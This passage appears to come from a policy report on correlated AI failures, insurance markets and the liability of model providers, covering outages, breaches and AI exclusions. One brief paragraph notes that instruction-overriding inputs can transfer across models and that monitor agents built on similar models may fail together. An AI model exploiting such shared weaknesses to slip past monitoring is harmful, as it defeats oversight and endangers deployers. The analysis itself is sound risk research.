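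Copies of a single model should have even more in common. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.68 between copies, measured by whether each one got a question right or wrong. This measure can also reflect how hard the questions are. If errors have a correlation of ρ, then N forecasters are worth about

N ÷ (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. With ρ at 0.68, ten copies are worth about 1.4 independent forecasters, and 1,000 copies only 1.5. In the experiment, a market of ten copies was right 68% of the time, no better than a single copy working alone (70%).

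#### Simulated markets

In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) studied how models act rather than which answers they give. They asked seven models to trade in 64 invented situations with different prices, trends and analysts' opinions. They then subtracted the part of each model's trading that responded to the gap between the price and the asset's true value, and compared what was left.

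That remaining behaviour was more alike among more capable models. Coming from the same company made no statistically significant difference. Ross and colleagues conclude that two highly capable models from different companies behave more alike than two weak models from the same company. If so, switching from one leading provider to another may spread the risk less than a deployer expects.

The evidence for this is thin. Seven models make only 21 pairs, and very few of those pairs shared a company, so the study could easily have missed a company effect. The behaviour it compared also wasn't necessarily mistaken, since a trader might reasonably respond to a trend or an analyst's opinion.

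Ross and colleagues also ran simulated markets in which copies of one model traded alongside traders that bought and sold at random. When the models had accurate information, a larger share of AI traders kept the price closer to the true value. The researchers then used commentary to tell every AI trader that the displayed value was 25–30% too high and that it should trade on a lower estimate. With only AI traders in the market, the average pricing error was five to seven times as large as with only random traders.

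The commentary told the models what to do, so the experiment partly measured how readily they follow bad instructions. Each market also used copies of only one model, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen in a market with several providers. It does show that similarity among traders can make a market work better or worse, depending on the information they share. A deployer that tested the model only with accurate information would have seen only the benefit.

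### The case for sharing

Raghavan, who helped start this debate, has since co-written a defence of shared algorithms with the philosopher Brian Hedden, *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan 2026), which mainly discusses hiring. A common worry is that if every employer uses the same algorithm, an applicant whom it undervalues will never find work. Hedden and Raghavan reply that the number of jobs stays the same. If two firms each hire one of three candidates, one candidate will be left without a job whether the firms use the same algorithm or different ones. If the rankings are random, each candidate has a one in three chance of being left out either way.

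Hedden and Raghavan concede that several different algorithms do better than one of the same quality, because each can identify candidates the others miss. But a single system can combine the information from all of them. In their simulations with 1,000 candidates, firms hired the best people when they all used the average of many independent estimates. Separate algorithms came a close second, and a single ordinary algorithm did worst. Hedden and Raghavan admit that combining estimates may be too expensive or impractical. They also think market forces limit the damage, since a firm can profit by looking for good candidates its rivals' algorithm has missed.

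Kim and colleagues found some support for shared accuracy in a hiring simulation with real résumés. Firms made the best hires when each used a recent model from a different company. Those models were more alike than a random selection, but their greater accuracy outweighed the loss of variety.

Their simulation also shows why the number of opportunities matters. When 20 firms each used a different model to choose a quarter of the applicants for interview, about 20% of applicants got no interviews. If the firms had chosen independently, only 0.3% would have got none. Some of the 20% may have been unsuitable for the job, but many of the interviews went to the same people.

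Accidents resemble these interviews more than they resemble jobs, because their number isn't fixed. If one hospital's software misses a tumour, that doesn't make another hospital's more likely to find one. Hedden and Raghavan acknowledge that their argument depends on a fixed number of places, and they leave medicine to future work. They also don't analyse outages or other sudden shocks, which Kleinberg and Raghavan described as the more familiar worry about shared algorithms.

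Still, a shared model might well be safer on average. A large provider can afford testing that 1,000 small firms can't, and it can correct an error for all of its customers at once. Suppose a shared model halves each firm's yearly risk of failure from 1% to 0.5%, and each failure does $100 million of harm. The average harm across the 1,000 firms falls from $1 billion a year to $500 million. But instead of about 10 firms failing every year, all 1,000 fail together about once in 200 years, doing $100 billion of harm. Society is better off with the shared model unless a disaster of that size does much more damage than the same accidents spread over time. That might happen if hospitals had nowhere to send their patients or repair crews couldn't keep up.

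Providers might be able to make their models fail together less often while keeping some of the benefits of sharing. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) studies this mathematically for a developer who trains several models on the same data. Some errors arise from random choices during training, so retraining can produce a model that gets the case right. Other errors arise because the data contain no examples of a particular group, and retraining on the same data won't fix those.

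If a group makes up one person in 1,000, a random sample of 1,000 people has a 37% chance of missing it completely. Every model trained on that sample might then treat the group badly while scoring well overall. A sample of 5,000 people has a 0.7% chance of missing the group. Deployers who build on the same base model can't necessarily protect themselves with a larger sample, because they may not know which groups the base model's training data left out.

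### Outages at shared suppliers

When a shared service stops working, the firms that rely on it usually notice within minutes and lose money themselves. This gives them a better reason to prepare for outages than for errors that nobody has noticed. The best-documented recent outage of this kind came from ordinary security software, not an AI model.

On July 19, 2024, the American company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million of its customers' Windows computers. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but staff had to repair many machines by hand. Airlines cancelled flights, hospitals postponed operations and some emergency call centres had trouble answering calls.

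Parametrix, which insures businesses against cloud outages, estimated that the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, lost $5.4 billion. It expected insurance to cover only 10–20% of this, or roughly $0.5 billion to $1.1 billion. CyberCube, which models cyber risks for insurers, estimated worldwide insured losses at $400 million to $1.5 billion.

Some companies had deliberately stayed one version behind on CrowdStrike's software so that others would discover any faults first. This gave them little protection from the crash, because this type of update went to everyone at the same time, whatever version they had. CrowdStrike later gave customers more control over when they receive such updates.

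Preparation did affect how quickly customers recovered. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days, while American and United recovered much sooner. Delta put its losses at $500 million and sued CrowdStrike, which said its contract limited what it owed to less than $10 million. In May 2025, a Georgia judge let most of the lawsuit go ahead.

Neither CrowdStrike nor its large customers went out of business after the outage. Takata, by contrast, went bankrupt over its airbags, while the carmakers that bought them survived. CrowdStrike's shares lost about a third of their value within weeks but passed their earlier level within a year. The outage cost other companies billions of dollars but moved very little business to CrowdStrike's competitors. CrowdStrike kept 97% of its subscription business, and its revenue grew by 29% in the financial year that included the outage. Customers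 may have stayed because replacing security software on thousands of computers is slow and risky, or because they thought CrowdStrike would be more careful afterwards.

AI providers have had outages too, though smaller ones. On June 10, 2025, a routine update disconnected many of OpenAI's servers from their network. The outage disrupted ChatGPT and the service that other companies build on for much of the day. A business with another provider ready could have switched.

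A backup model from a different provider can fail at the same time as the main one. On November 18, 2025, a fault at Cloudflare, which handles internet traffic for millions of websites, made both ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude unavailable to many users for several hours. OpenAI and Anthropic train their own models, but both relied on Cloudflare to connect users to their websites. A deployer checking whether its backup is independent therefore also has to check which suppliers the two providers share.

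Market discipline works better against outages than against other shared failures. A shop whose AI assistant stops working loses sales and can compare that loss with the price of a backup. But it has no reason to count the wider benefit of staying open when its competitors can't. The harm can also outlast the outage. If a hospital has let go of the staff who used to do the work by hand, even a short interruption may harm patients.

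### Shared security weaknesses

An attacker can turn one supplier's weakness into losses at hundreds of companies. In August 2025, thieves did this through Drift, an AI chat agent owned by Salesloft that companies put on their websites to talk to potential buyers. Many of these companies had connected Drift to the sales records they kept with Salesforce. The thieves stole the digital keys for those connections and used them to copy the companies' data over about ten days. Google's security researchers estimated that the theft may have affected more than 700 organisations.

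The chat agent was worth attacking because it had continuing access to its customers' records, which was also part of what made it useful. The agent made no mistake, and the attack didn't depend on a flaw in its language model. Companies that deploy AI agents often give them this kind of continuing access.

Some of the victims were security companies, including Cloudflare, Palo Alto Networks and Zscaler. Cloudflare found that the stolen records included messages customers had sent to its support staff, some containing passwords or other secrets. Those customers may never have heard of Drift, and they had no way to judge Salesloft's security.

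Customers' precautions mattered more here than in the CrowdStrike outage. The identity company Okta also used Drift, but its Salesforce account accepted connections only from approved internet addresses, a restriction close to the rule of least privilege, so the stolen key didn't work. But even if every customer had learned from Okta's example, Okta would have gained little business from this precaution, because few buyers choose a supplier by how it configures its sales software.

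Salesforce and Salesloft cancelled the keys on August 20, and Salesloft took Drift offline in early September. Salesloft stayed in business and later merged with Clari, another sales software company. Stopping the product closed that route into customers' systems, but the thieves still had the data they had copied.

Narayanan and Kapoor warn that a weakness in a language model could do even wider damage. An input that makes one model ignore its instructions sometimes works on other models too. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, describe the same danger inside a single organisation. They warn of "monoculture collapse", in which AI agents built on similar models have the same vulnerabilities. An agent meant to catch another's mistakes may then fail on the same input.

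Deployers can't judge the danger of an attack on a shared model from how often attacks have happened. An attacker can keep a weakness secret until enough companies depend on the model, then use it against all of them at once, whereas a server fault happens whether or not anyone would profit from it.

Sharing a provider also makes defence easier when deployers use the model through the provider's servers, because the provider can fix the weakness for all of them at once. Deployers that run their own copies have to install the fix themselves, and a struggling firm with no security staff may never do so.

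## Whether insurers discipline careless AI deployment

An insurer loses money when its customers cause accidents, so it has a reason to make them more careful. Unlike a court, it can act before anyone gets hurt. If insurers did this well, careless deployers would pay more or lose their coverage long before they failed. In Shavell's model, insurers can make firms more careful only if they can tell careful firms from careless ones. Cyber insurers have been trying to tell them apart for more than two decades, while AI insurers have only recently started.

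### An insurer's tools

The simplest tool is the premium. In the earlier example, full cover costs a careless deployer $2 million a year and a careful one $0.5 million. An insurer that can observe care could therefore offer a discount of up to 75%. Because the care costs $0.5 million, any discount above 25% makes it worthwhile.

An insurer that can't observe how much care a firm takes can set a deductible, the part of each loss that the customer pays, but this does little to discipline a judgment-proof firm. The deployer in the example takes care only if it has about $33 million at stake, and it has just $10 million.

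Insurers can also audit a customer before selling it a policy, monitor it afterwards, and make cover conditional on precautions, such as having a doctor check a chatbot's medical advice. Trout adds that they can fund safety research and lobby for stricter laws. If a customer breaks a condition, the insurer can refuse to pay, but then the people the customer injured can collect only from the customer's own assets.

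An insurer's last resort is to refuse to sell or renew a policy. This stops only careless firms that can't operate without insurance. Texas drillers needed a bond or insurance to keep their licences, but most AI deployers don't need either.

### What cyber insurers did

Woods and Moore (2019), in *Does insurance have a future in governing cybersecurity?*, compared these hopes with what cyber insurers were doing. They interviewed nine underwriters (the people who decide whom to insure and at what price) in the Lloyd's of London market and reviewed several earlier studies. They concluded that cyber insurance was "a weak form of governance".

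Premiums often had little to do with security. Sasha Romanosky and others examined 235 documents that insurers filed with US regulators and found that 45% of the pricing formulas ignored security. The underwriters whom Woods and Moore interviewed did give discounts for good security overall, but one said that keeping good logs wouldn't earn as much as 10%. A 10% discount would save the AI deployer $0.2 million, which is less than the $0.5 million that care costs.

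Insurers also learned little about their customers. Romanosky's group found that application forms asked only basic questions about technical systems. Large clients often answered questions by phone instead, and some questions went unanswered. Brokers, who earn a commission on each sale, steered clients towards the insurers that asked for the least information. An insurer that asked harder questions risked losing customers to one that didn't, which created another race to the bottom.

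Few contracts required even basic precautions. In one unusual case, an insurer refused to cover a breach at the hospital group Cottage Health, which had allegedly left default settings and outdated software in place after telling the insurer otherwise. According to Woods and Moore, many people in the industry thought Cottage should have negotiated the terms the insurer relied on out of its contract.

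Insurers were more useful after an attack, when they paid for specialists to help the customer respond. All nine underwriters thought this reduced losses, and it may also limit harm to outsiders.

The cyber insurance market changed when ransomware made attacks much more expensive for insurers. Woods, in *A Turning Point for Cyber Insurance*, argues that buyers had previously sought out the insurers with the lowest standards and prices, and that ransomware created room for insurers that could price risk accurately and push customers to improve their security. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, reports that insurers now scan customers' systems continuously and have agreed on some precautions to require, such as a second proof of identity at login.

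This is good evidence that insurers can make their customers do more about security, but insurers began doing so only after heavy losses. The evidence doesn't show how many attacks the new requirements have prevented.

Newer claims data is inconclusive. Global Finance (2026) reports that the average claim from the insurer Chubb's large US corporate customers rose from $700,000 in 2020 to $4.4 million in 2025. Worse security could explain the rise, but so could more ambitious attackers, or better security that stopped the smaller attacks that used to lower the average. Cyber insurance prices have fallen by about 30% from their mid-2022 peak. If they fell because insurers are competing harder for customers, insurers may struggle to maintain their standards.

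### Secrecy after a breach

An insurer can reward the right precautions only if it knows which ones work. For *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023) interviewed more than 60 people, including lawyers, investigators, insurers and regulators, and found that lawyers often prevent insurers from learning this. (This is Daniel Schwarcz, not the author of the 1999 paper on judgment proofing.)

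American courts generally let a client keep communications with its lawyer secret, and this protection can extend to an investigator the lawyer hires. Companies therefore often put a lawyer in charge of the investigation after a breach. The lawyer may tell the investigators not to recommend improvements, and may refuse to give the insurer anything in writing. Lawyers increasingly ask for no final report. The company then learns less about preventing another breach, and its insurer can't compare the precautions that failed with those that worked.

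Insurers helped create this problem. Lawsuits were among the largest costs of the early breaches, so insurers quickly brought in lawyers to reduce that cost. Trout, who is more hopeful about insurance, concedes that an insurer can sometimes save more by spending on lawyers than on safety. If victims can't prove that a company was negligent, the insurer pays less even though the company is no safer.

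Courts have since narrowed the protection. In *Privilege Under Pressure*, Dissent (2025) relays advice from lawyers at Greenberg Traurig to assume that the protection won't cover communications with investigators. Narrower protection may expose more findings, but it also gives lawyers another reason to avoid written reports. Schwarcz and colleagues propose protecting the investigation itself while requiring companies to disclose specific evidence about how the breach happened.

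The same secrecy could do more damage in AI insurance, because insurers have so few past accidents to learn from.

### The dispute over regulation by insurance

In a 2022 article, *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance*, Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz doubted that insurers generally make their customers safer. Trout summarises sceptics' examples of insurers underpricing risks to win customers, failing to coordinate with each other, and encouraging customers to tick boxes or hide information. Much of this matches the record of cyber insurance. Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff have since argued that insurers are unlikely to price AI cover in a way that makes companies safer.

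Trout argues, in a reply republished by the Institute for Law and AI (LawAI), that the effect of insurance depends on how careful firms would be without it. If they would take proper care anyway, insurance can only make them less careful. But if they are careless because of limited liability, competition or overconfidence, an insurer may be able to make them more careful.

For example, an insurer might fund safety research that its customers wouldn't, such as the $0.5 million programme that none of the five firms in the earlier example would pay for alone. An insurer covering all five would save $1.5 million and could afford the research. But if five insurers each covered one firm, none would have enough reason to pay for it. This is one reason Trout favours a single specialised insurer for the largest AI developers, ideally a mutual (an insurer owned by its customers).

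Trout's historical evidence is suggestive. After American states made employers pay for workplace injuries, insurers sent safety engineers into factories, and injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945. In the 1970s, nuclear insurers estimated that a serious incident would happen about once every 400 years of a reactor's operation, while the government estimated once every 20,000 years. Trout says the insurers were roughly right. But factories changed in many other ways over those two decades, and nuclear plants also have government inspectors.

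The two sides disagree less than it first appears. Trout doesn't expect insurers to control catastrophic AI risks unless the government intervenes, and says that sceptics also accept that a dedicated insurer with enough power over its customers can work. But such an insurer would suit a few large developers better than thousands of deployers, which buy from competing insurers and often use brokers, much as cyber insurance customers do. The record of cyber insurance is therefore probably a better guide to how insurers will treat ordinary deployers. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells AI insurance and so has a commercial interest in the debate.

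### Claims that arrive together

An insurer can afford to pay for accidents because only a few of its customers have one in a typical year. Accumulation risk is the danger that a single event triggers claims from many customers at once. Böhme and Kataria (2006), in *Models and Measures for Correlation in Cyber-Insurance*, explained why this differs from the danger that many systems inside one company fail together.

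A company wants insurance more when its AI systems tend to fail together. Suppose it has ten systems, each with a 1% chance of causing a $1 million loss in a given year. If the systems fail independently, the company has a 0.4% chance of losing more than $1 million. If they always fail together, it has a 1% chance of losing $10 million. The average loss is $100,000 a year in both cases, but a $10 million loss could ruin the company.

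Correlation across companies makes insurance more expensive. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 deployers for $1 million each, and each has a 1% chance of making a claim in a given year. Average claims are $10 million a year. The insurer also needs enough money for a very bad year, and investors who put up that money want a return. If they want 10% a year, the insurer has to collect

total premiums = average claims + 10% × (claims in a very bad year − total premiums)

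If the accidents are independent, the insurer should expect about 19 claims in the worst year out of 200, so it has to collect about $10.8 million, or $10,800 from each deployer. Suppose instead that half of each deployer's risk comes from a flaw in a model they all share. About once in 200 years, all 1,000 deployers claim together, and the insurer needs $1 billion. It has to charge each deployer about $100,000 for cover against an average loss of $10,000. Few would buy it, and the insurer might not find investors willing to risk $1 billion.

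Insider attacks are easier to insure than most other cyber risks because a dishonest employee can damage many of one company's systems but usually can't reach another company's. A computer worm can damage many systems at many companies. Böhme and Kataria's *On the Limits of Cyber-Insurance* (2006) combines the correlation of damage within a company and across companies to work out when an insurance market can exist.

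Some AI accidents affect one company, while others could affect many at once. PocketOS lost its database partly because an access key had too many permissions, a mistake that didn't affect other companies. An insurer could cover many mistakes like this. But a flaw in a widely used model could affect all of one deployer's systems and thousands of other deployers too. Deployers would therefore most want insurance against the losses that insurers are least able to cover.

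Cyber insurers already face this problem on a large scale. *The Art (and Peril) of Modeling Catastrophic Cyber Risk* (Hervé-Mignucci, 2023) gives estimates of $14 billion for annual global cyber premiums and $15.6 billion to $33.4 billion for losses in a one-in-200-year event. One such event could therefore cost insurers more than a year's premiums, perhaps more than twice as much. The CrowdStrike outage cost them far less than that.

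CyberCube estimates that insurers could reduce their losses by up to 42% by spreading policies across different industries, countries and technologies (Insurance Times, 2025). But an insurer can do this only if it knows which suppliers its customers depend on, and one underwriter in Woods and Moore's study suggested that companies could buy cyber insurance without naming those suppliers.

If insurers had this information, they could charge deployers more for using the most popular AI model, even if it were the safest. Deployers would then have a reason to consider the shared risk, which they otherwise ignore when choosing a model.

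### AI exclusions

Insurers wrote many business policies before companies began using generative AI. These policies neither mention nor exclude it, so any cover they give for AI losses is called silent coverage. The think tank CSIS says in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) that people generally agree these policies cover AI. Rosanes (2026) is less confident, and warns in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* that silent wording could lead to disputes over claims.

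Silent coverage may compensate victims, but it does little to discipline deployers. In February 2026, the reinsurance broker Lockton Re said that general liability insurers do not model or price AI risks. If so, a company pays the same premium whether it uses AI carefully, carelessly or not at all.

The Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, published forms that let insurers exclude generative AI from general liability policies from January 2026. These policies pay when a business injures someone or damages property. The broadest form, CG 40 47, excludes bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation. ISO's *Exclusion* (2025), form CG 40 48, excludes only personal and advertising injury. A third form, CG 35 08, applies to separate cover for products and completed work, and excludes bodily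 injury and property damage "arising out of" generative AI.

The forms define generative AI as a system trained on data that can create "content or responses", according to Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. That clearly covers a chatbot, but it may not cover a tool that only produces a risk score, such as Epic's sepsis predictor, so some disputes will probably continue.

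The exclusions don't depend on how careful the customer was. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) gives the example of a builder who uses AI only for one cost estimate. If that estimate contributes to a later claim, the insurer may be able to refuse to pay. CSIS reports that the insurer W.R. Berkley has proposed going further and excluding claims that involve "any actual or alleged use" of AI.

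More than 60 insurers filed AI exclusions with state regulators in 2026, and regulators have reportedly approved more than 80% of requests. *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026) lists Chubb, Travelers, Berkshire Hathaway and AIG among the insurers that had filed by April. Trades Coverage, which sells insurance, counted 4,078 filings nationwide by the end of July, 2,369 of them in force.

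Despite that article's headline, the 2,369 are filings, not policies. A filing lets an insurer use an exclusion but doesn't require it to, and AIG has said it has no current plans to use its exclusion. A lawyer quoted in *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) expects the filings to lead to adoption soon, and Gallagher's *What construction companies should know* says the broadest form is beginning to appear on policies. None of this shows how many companies have lost cover.

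### Explicit cover for AI

Other insurers have begun to sell cover that explicitly includes AI. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions as of May 2026. The table shows some of the products.

| Product | What it covers | Terms or launch |
|---|---|---|
| Munich Re's aiSure | AI that performs worse than its seller guaranteed | Sold since 2018, with a limit on each guarantee |
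| Armilla | Model errors and failures of AI agents | Up to $25 million |
| AIUC | Harm from AI agents, including false answers and data leaks | Up to $50 million, linked to an audit |
| Testudo | AI liability for medium-sized companies | Sold since January 2026 |
| HSB | AI liability for small businesses | Sold since March 2026 |
| Apollo ibott | Liability for autonomous systems | Includes a programme for Uber |
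| Coalition | Cyber incidents involving AI, and help after a deepfake | Deepfake cover announced in December 2025 |

Leung and colleagues relied mostly on what insurers say publicly, so a customer's contract may cover less than those statements suggest. More established insurers have also entered the market. CSIS reports that CFC added explicit AI cover to seven kinds of policy in June 2026.

Some of these insurers check what they are insuring. AIUC uses an audit against a standard called AIUC-1, and Munich Re evaluated an AI mortgage-screening tool before insuring its performance. Beazley requires customers to explain how they manage AI before it covers them. An audit or a direct test is more promising than a questionnaire, because cyber insurers learned little from theirs. An insurer that must pay for accidents has a reason to test properly, though it may be tempted to approve a customer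 whose premium it wants.

Nobody can yet tell whether these checks make deployers safer. Armilla and AIUC have sold this cover for less than two years, and no insurer selling it has published detailed loss figures. The cover also doesn't closely match the harm that people report. Seven products cover model drift, in which a model gets worse as the world changes, but Leung and colleagues cite a companion study of 3,054 AI incidents that found none caused by drift. Only three products cover deepfake fraud, the most common recent problem. The mismatch may arise partly because drift is gradual and people don't recognise it as an incident.

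None of the insurance products covers the combined losses of many companies when a model they share fails. Even for one company, CSIS puts the largest policy limits at $25 million to $50 million.

Deployers can't expect to recover much from their model providers either. OpenAI's standard business terms limit its liability to a customer to the fees the customer paid over the previous 12 months, and other providers have similar terms. A deployer that paid $200,000 over that period could recover no more than that from its provider after a $100 million accident. The main exception is for intellectual property claims, which several providers promise to cover.

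### Whether exclusions make deployers more careful

The effect of an exclusion depends on how much the deployer has to lose. For the same $100 million accident as before, the table compares a deployer with $10 million in assets to one with $50 million. It assumes that the insurer selling explicit cover can observe how careful the deployer is and price that care accurately.

| Insurance | Choice of the $10 million firm | Choice of the $50 million firm | Available to the smaller firm's victims |
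|---|---|---|---|
| Silent coverage for the full $100 million | No care | No care | $100 million |
| None, because the policy excludes AI | No care | Care | $10 million |
| Explicit cover for $50 million, premium depends on care | Care | Care | About $59 million |

Removing silent coverage makes the larger firm take care, but the smaller firm still doesn't, and its victims lose most of their compensation. In practice, they would probably lose less than the table suggests, since a small company's general liability policy often pays only about $1 million per accident. But even $1 million could matter a great deal to someone injured by a company with almost no assets.

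An exclusion also can't deter a company that doesn't know about it. In *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026), Lucas says that most brokers' clients haven't checked whether their policies still cover AI. In *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026), Erin Kenneally similarly says that many companies have lost AI cover without knowing it. Lucas was writing for people who sell insurance, and Kenneally's company provides evidence to insurers, so both had reasons to emphasise the problem. But if they are right, exclusions are depriving victims of compensation without changing how deployers behave.

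Explicit cover would do more to make the smaller firm careful, even with a limit of $50 million, but the firm would be unlikely to buy it voluntarily. Without insurance, being careless costs the firm an average of $0.2 million a year in lost assets. With explicit cover, its cheapest option costs about $0.8 million a year, including the premium, spending on care and the risk it still bears.

Only about 10% of small and medium-sized firms worldwide have cyber insurance, according to estimates cited by the Geneva Association, an insurance industry think tank. According to Rosanes, separate cyber policies were already available when ISO addressed cyber risk in general liability policies, but no AI policy sold through the ordinary state-regulated market yet replaces the coverage that the new exclusions remove. Some of the AI insurance products that Leung and colleagues studied come from outside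 that market, which gives buyers less protection if the insurer itself fails.

CSIS expects exclusions to have a stronger effect, because many businesses won't work with a supplier that can't prove it has insurance. It compares this to oil tankers, which most major ports won't admit without liability cover. A hospital could similarly refuse to buy diagnostic software from an uninsured company. That would put pressure on the company, provided the hospital checks that any policy covers AI and has a high enough limit. A chatbot company that sells subscriptions to the public faces no such pressure, because its customers are unlikely to ask about its insurance.

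## Harms larger than any one company can pay

If a deployer with $10 million in assets and no insurance causes a $100 million accident, at least $90 million of the damage is more than it can pay. The victims may then seek the rest from the company that supplied the AI model, which is usually much richer. But they have to convince a court that that company is responsible too, and some disasters would cost more than even a very rich provider could pay.

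### When victims can sue the model provider

A deployer's bankruptcy normally pauses lawsuits against the deployer but not against other companies. Victims can still sue the model's provider, but to win they generally have to show that it was careless or sold something defective. American courts tend to hold a component's supplier liable if the component was defective, or if the supplier played a large part in building it into the finished product. A provider therefore has a weak defence if its model recommends dangerous drug doses in every app that uses it, and a better one if the model works well but a deployer used it for diagnosis against the provider's instructions.

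Some courts have let such claims go forward. In the lawsuit over Sewell Setzer's death, the judge allowed his mother to argue that Google had supplied a component of Character.AI's product. In 2024, a federal judge in California let a rejected job applicant sue Workday, which sells hiring software, on the theory that it had acted as the employers' agent. Neither ruling decided whether the company was liable.

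Victims may struggle to prove that the fault lay in the model, because deployers write their own instructions, add their own data and connect the model to other software. After the PocketOS deletion, people disagreed about which company was to blame. American courts also generally reject negligence claims from plaintiffs who had no prior relationship with the defendant and lost only money, which would exclude many businesses hurt by an outage.

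European law is becoming more favourable to victims. A revised EU directive on defective products covers software that goes on sale after December 9, 2026. It lets injured people sue the maker of a defective component as well as the maker of the finished product.

A provider's contract with a deployer can limit what the deployer recovers from the provider, but it can't take away the rights of people who never signed it. The limit matters if the deployer goes bankrupt, because its claim against the provider is one of the assets its creditors share. Recovery is usually capped at about a year's fees, so that claim adds little to what victims can collect.

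Providers' terms also often require the deployer to repay them for lawsuits over its use of the model. A bankrupt deployer can't keep that promise. A provider that expects to lose such lawsuits therefore has a reason to check what its customers are doing and whether they have insurance.

### Who pays when several companies are at fault

Under joint and several liability, each company responsible for the same harm may owe the victims the whole sum. A company that pays more than its share can try to recover the excess from the others. Under proportionate liability, each company owes only its own share.

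Suppose a jury finds the $10 million deployer 80% responsible for a $100 million accident and the model provider 20%. The table is based on the assumption that the deployer has no other creditors.

| Rule | Deployer pays | Provider pays | Victims go without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint and several liability | $10 million | $90 million | Nothing |
| Proportionate liability | $10 million | $20 million | $70 million |

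The rule varies by state and sometimes by type of case. Florida has largely abolished joint and several liability, so Tesla owed only its one-third share of the compensation for the 2019 Autopilot crash, about $43 million out of $129 million. The rest of the $243 million verdict against Tesla was punitive damages.

Joint and several liability helps victims collect, but it may make small firms less careful. Victims have little reason to sue a small firm with no money if they can collect everything from a rich one. The rich defendant also has little reason to bring the small firm into the case, because it will have to cover the small firm's share anyway. Under proportionate liability, the rich defendant can reduce its bill by showing that the small firm was at fault.

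*Does Tort Reform Matter in Environmental Outcomes?* (Marchand 2016), a master's-level essay for the Mercatus Center, tested this with data on toxic emissions in 49 states from 1991 to 2012. Three years after a state limited joint and several liability, releases per facility were about 15% lower than expected. Fewer small manufacturers opened, which fits the idea that the change made it more expensive to run a small, dangerous firm. Marchand also describes two studies of medicine by Janet Currie, Bentley MacLeod and others, which found that complications in childbirth and deaths from accidental injuries fell after similar reforms.

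The evidence on emissions is weak. The 15% result is barely statistically significant, and the two-year estimate isn't significant. Marchand had no data on individual firms, so the study can't show whether the firms that cut their emissions were the ones with few assets. It also couldn't account for how strictly each state inspected its factories.

Even if the finding is right, it may not carry over to AI. A chemical company sued alongside a small polluter often had no control over what the polluter did. A model provider, however, can refuse to serve a careless deployer, limit what the model will do for it, or demand proof of insurance. Joint and several liability would give the provider a strong reason to use these powers, which might more than offset the weaker pressure on the deployer. This wouldn't work for a model that deployers have downloaded, because the provider can't withdraw their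 access.

### How much model providers could pay

Trout considers it extremely unlikely that a $20 billion judgment would bankrupt Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta or Amazon, because each had net assets in the hundreds of billions of dollars in 2025. That sum is roughly the most that private insurers would cover for one company. Victims would still need a claim against the parent company, not just against a subsidiary with little money.

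In 2025, Trout thought a $20 billion judgment could plausibly bankrupt many of the start-ups, including Anthropic, though Anthropic might have been able to raise the money. Anthropic has since become much richer. In its November filing with the Securities and Exchange Commission, it reported $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). A $20 billion judgment would take about 14% of that.

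Some of this money might not be there after a disaster. Lenders can often refuse credit to a company whose prospects have suddenly worsened. Anthropic also plans to spend its cash. Nolan reports that it has committed to about $895 billion of spending, six times its available funds, mostly on computing and infrastructure. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) adds that this total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion in expected computing payments.

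Long-term commitments to buy computing capacity could also reduce what victims recover in a bankruptcy. A bankrupt company can usually cancel a long-term contract, but the supplier then has a claim for its losses, which generally has the same priority as the victims' claims. Suppose an AI developer fails with $100 billion left after causing $125 billion of harm. If the victims are its only creditors, they recover 80% of their losses. If suppliers are also owed $300 billion for cancelled contracts, the victims recover only about 24%, or $29 billion. The suppliers' actual claims might be much smaller, because they could sell the computing capacity to someone else.

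OpenAI is still private, and its finances are less clear. The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) reports that it will spend $45 billion more than it takes in this year and another $40 billion next year. *OpenAI账面超千亿现金，照现在的烧钱速度还能撑多久？* (慢富生活, 2026), an AI-written article that cites the Chinese news agency Cailianshe, puts OpenAI's cash at more than $100 billion at the end of September. If that is right, OpenAI could pay $20 billion, but its cash would run out about six months sooner.

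OpenAI would have little else for victims to claim. In June, it had no debt and was spending only $46 million a quarter on physical assets, according to *OpenAI's light balance sheet faces a hard IPO look* (Dina, 2026). Victims would benefit from having no lenders ahead of them, but OpenAI mostly rents its computers and has few buildings or machines to sell.

Some disasters also cost far more than $20 billion. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) cites $125 billion in damage from Hurricane Katrina and an estimated $16 trillion cost to the United States from the coronavirus pandemic. Anthropic might just be able to pay for a disaster the size of Katrina if it could use every dollar it reports, but the pandemic's estimated cost is more than 100 times its available funds. These comparisons don't show how likely an AI disaster of either size is, or how much of the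 damage a court would make the developer pay.

### Why revenue and market value mislead

A company with high revenue may have nothing left after paying its bills. *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) reports that OpenAI had an operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter even though its revenue grew by about half. Companies also calculate revenue in different ways. In October, OpenAI put its annualized revenue, an estimate of a year's sales at the current pace, at about $50 billion, which was $20 billion less than it had told investors a month earlier.

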